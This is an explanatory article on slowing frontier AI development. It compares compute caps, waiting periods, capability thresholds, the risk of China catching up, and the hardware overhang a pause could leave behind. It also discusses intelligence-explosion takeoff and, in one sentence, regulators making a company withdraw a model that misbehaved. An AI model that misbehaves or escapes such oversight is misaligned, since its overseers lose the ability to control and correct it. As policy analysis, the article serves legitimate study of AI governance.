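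Lowering the share from their illustrative 66 per cent to 15 per cent cuts research compute 4.4-fold. If the company's fleet quadruples every year, after 13 months the capped company has as much research compute as it had just before the cap began, and better algorithms. The cap therefore can't delay progress by more than about 13 months in a model of this kind, and Dean and Larsen's estimate is close to that limit. If compute grew only 2.3-fold a year, the limit would be 21 months.

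The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written soon after the employees' letter, simulates a policy that sets minimum shares of compute for uses other than capabilities research. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. The simulation starts the policy when AI has fully automated coding, and assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as devoting another 5 per cent of compute to them would.

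An effective 10 per cent is a 6.6-fold cut from 66 per cent. If each tenfold cut slows takeoff sixfold, this one slows it a little more than fourfold while the fleet stays the same size. With the fleet quadrupling every year, the maximum delay is 16 months. Tightening the limit from 15 to 10 per cent adds only about three months, because the fleet's growth makes up for the difference so quickly.

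Requiring publication spares auditors from having to judge whether research counts as safety work. That judgement is almost impossible, because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about it than any regulator. A company that has to publish its results pays the full cost of the compute but shares the benefit with its competitors, so it has little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work. However, it may keep its best algorithms out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at 5 per cent and raising the share once the rules work.

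A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would stay effective for longer than a cap on its share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap of this kind, a progressive tax on research compute below it, and a separate limit on individual training runs. If a company's total compute quadrupled each year, a percentage cap would let its research compute grow 16-fold in two years, while a company already at the hard cap could not add any. A percentage cap may also encourage companies to buy more chips, since a larger fleet would be their only way to get more research compute.

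Any of these limits requires outsiders to know how a company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies log their computing jobs, classify them by purpose and publish the totals, with an independent auditor checking the figures.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits which AI models may do research, not how much compute the research may use. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He compared the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

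The AI Futures Project simulated both versions and Anthropic's decision to start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delays, which the table lists alongside the 15 per cent cap.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
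| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

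Full automation of AI research is delayed by roughly the length of one wait, and automation of white-collar work by almost two waits. The second delay is longer because AI does most of the research between the two milestones. Researchers using an older model make slower progress, so the next model is also later or weaker, and the lost progress accumulates.

The same rule has a larger effect when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the best model available after a 75-day wait has 40 per cent less of it than the newest model. If progress is twice as fast, with effective compute growing 144-fold a year, the gap is 64 per cent. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because the wait has most effect in a rapid takeoff and little effect if sceptics are right that there won't be one. By contrast, a constant percentage cap delays progress mostly at lower levels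 of ability, before the most dangerous period. The project has also suggested a nine-month wait.

The estimates for 60 to 90 days are generous, as Lifland acknowledges, because the simulation applies the wait to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, and a company might make many small advances between one such model and the next.

Even a two-month delay is noticeable on the project's current forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that the project considers AI that fully automates research more likely than not by the end of 2027. thezvi's own estimate is a little under 50 per cent.

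### Why a six-week delay becomes three days

The effect of a single pause fades because later training soon outweighs the training the company missed. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year and a company stops all training for six weeks while its researchers keep improving the algorithms. It ends the pause with about 25 per cent less effective compute than it would have had. A year later it has done 12 times as much training, so the missing part is only 2 per cent of the total. At that rate of growth, the company makes up the difference in three days.

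This simplified calculation leaves out two opposing effects. The company can use the waiting chips to run experiments or train existing models further, which shortens the delay. But its researchers have to work with a weaker AI model for a while, which slows algorithmic progress too.

Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. A likely reason is that real pretraining happens in large steps. Much of the later training builds on the new base model, so starting pretraining late can delay work that would go ahead in a simulation where training is continuous.

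Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because he was judging it by its effect on the race between companies. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that delays by six weeks can lose customers or the lead. The delay also gives Anthropic six more weeks for its stated purpose of improving one model's security and alignment before training it. The simulation's three-day figure measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives.

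Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. But the company's October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, a 60- to 90-day wait gains less than half a year. Amodei's proposal would let a government agency lengthen that wait substantially, and the simulation suggests that the agency would have to do so to gain the year or two he wants.

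### Thresholds instead of caps

Amodei would prefer that governments block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule doesn't restrict companies while their models are safe, and it gives them a reason to make their models safer, whereas a cap on compute slows careful and careless companies equally.

The AI Futures Project accepted much of this argument in the summer. Its best guess was that an ideal system would limit risk, with independent assessors estimating the danger each company creates. Such a system could slow research once AI is highly capable, when extra time is most valuable, and could make a company withdraw a model that misbehaved. But the assessors would need great skill and would face pressure from the companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.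 Lifland now prefers compute caps, because a regulator can enforce them without knowing how dangerous a model is.

IFP combines the two approaches. It would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing applications such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP thinks slowing AI has real drawbacks, including delayed medical discoveries, and that the evidence justifies preparing for pacing but not yet imposing it.

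Thresholds are much harder to simulate than caps. To simulate a cap, a modeller can reduce research compute to 15 per cent and rerun the model. The length of a pause at a threshold, however, depends on how quickly researchers solve the safety problem, which none of these models predicts. The lack of a published figure for thresholds is therefore not evidence that they would provide less time than caps.

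### Whether China would catch up

Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

That lead partly depends on Chinese developers' ability to follow American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would grow from six or seven months to 13 or 14 if its developers did not follow American work. Chinese developers train on the output of American models, copy techniques that American companies have already tested, and buy training data a few months after its release, when it is cheaper. If American progress slows, they have less to copy. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would take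 about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

By these estimates, a cap that delays American AI by a year could erase most of its lead over China. ChinaTalk estimates that lead at 13 to 14 months, so the United States would be only one or two months ahead if Chinese developers kept up the pace they could manage alone. But a cap would slow American companies without stopping them, so Chinese developers would still have some new American work to follow.

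The cap's effect on relative research speed depends on how much more compute American labs have than Chinese ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. The 15 per cent cap would cut the American lab's research compute 4.4-fold. If the Chinese lab kept spending two-thirds of its compute on research, the American lab would then have 0.8 times as much research compute as the Chinese lab and would work slightly more slowly. ChinaTalk cites a 16-fold advantage for the top American labs, which would still leave a capped lab with 3.6 times as much research compute as its Chinese counterpart.

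Parrack nevertheless concludes that the United States has room for pacing. An American company could limit its research compute to twice that of its Chinese rival and use the rest for safety, security and customers. By Parrack's own figures, this limit is looser than Dean and Larsen's 15 per cent cap, so Parrack's argument doesn't show that the United States has room for the stricter cap.

Pacing might protect the lead if companies used the time to improve security. A company that races ahead with weak security may soon have its model stolen, losing most of the advantage it gained from months of progress. According to ChinaTalk, limits on research compute would probably shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about delaying the public release of new models for testing, since research would continue and Chinese developers would have to wait for the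 models they learn from.

In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps its advantage if it tightens chip export controls and restricts copying, while Chinese companies catch up if it does neither. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi goes further than Amodei and argues that the American lead is large enough to make China a manageable problem even during a pause.

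The estimates support a domestic slowdown of several months, perhaps a year, but not one of many years. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China.

### Catching up after a pause

A pause may gain less time than it appears to if developers can quickly make up the lost progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean how much leading developers could rapidly increase their systems' abilities if the rules allowed it. A restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can then make up most of the progress they lost.

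The language-model boom began with an overhang of existing chip production that AI companies could take over. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Chips are now scarce, so few sit unused, but a cap on research would create a new reserve of chips that serve customers and could return to research within days.

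If a company lifted a 15 per cent cap and went back to using 66 per cent of its compute for research, its research compute would rise 4.4-fold and, by the sixfold rule, progress would speed up roughly threefold. The company would regain its old speed but still lack the discoveries it might have made during the cap. It would make some of them quickly, because the easier ideas would still be undiscovered, and so recover part of the lost time. Discoveries that depend on results from earlier experiments would take longer.

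In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the United States and China agree to slow AI together and postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries audit. They raise a ceiling on AI ability at the same pace in both countries, then hold it for years at the level of top human experts. The project calculates that a secret effort using the 1.5 per cent of chips that were not located would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

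Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, takeoff would therefore run 25 times as fast as without the extra chips, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same takeoff would run about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

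The second figure extrapolates the rule too far, because the modellers derived their version of it for a tenfold change in compute and Forethought applies it to a 10,000-fold change. More chips also can't always shorten training runs and experiments. But even a takeoff 25 times as fast would leave governments little time to react.

Extra chips matter most to people who doubt that a software intelligence explosion is possible today. If research is short of compute, as they argue, ten years of chip production under the agreement might remove the shortage and make possible the explosion the agreement was meant to prevent. The extra chips add less risk in the view of someone who expects a disastrous takeoff without an agreement.

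In AI 2040, two countries enforce limits on compute by threatening each other's computing power. Each builds its data centres where the other can destroy them, and its chips stop working unless the other keeps sending a coded signal. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would have to detect a violation within days and then lose much of its own economy's computing power when its rival retaliated.

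Forethought leans towards the opposite plan of stopping hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. This creates less of an overhang, and governments could easily allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy existing data centres. The main objection is that large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning they can't. Another is that algorithmic improvements are easier to steal than data centres.

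A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply alone could cause a delay of 15 to 30 years, even if algorithmic research continued. Another feared that researchers would find an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains depended on scale, which gives some support to the first view. But a restriction lasting decades would give researchers a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well on few chips.
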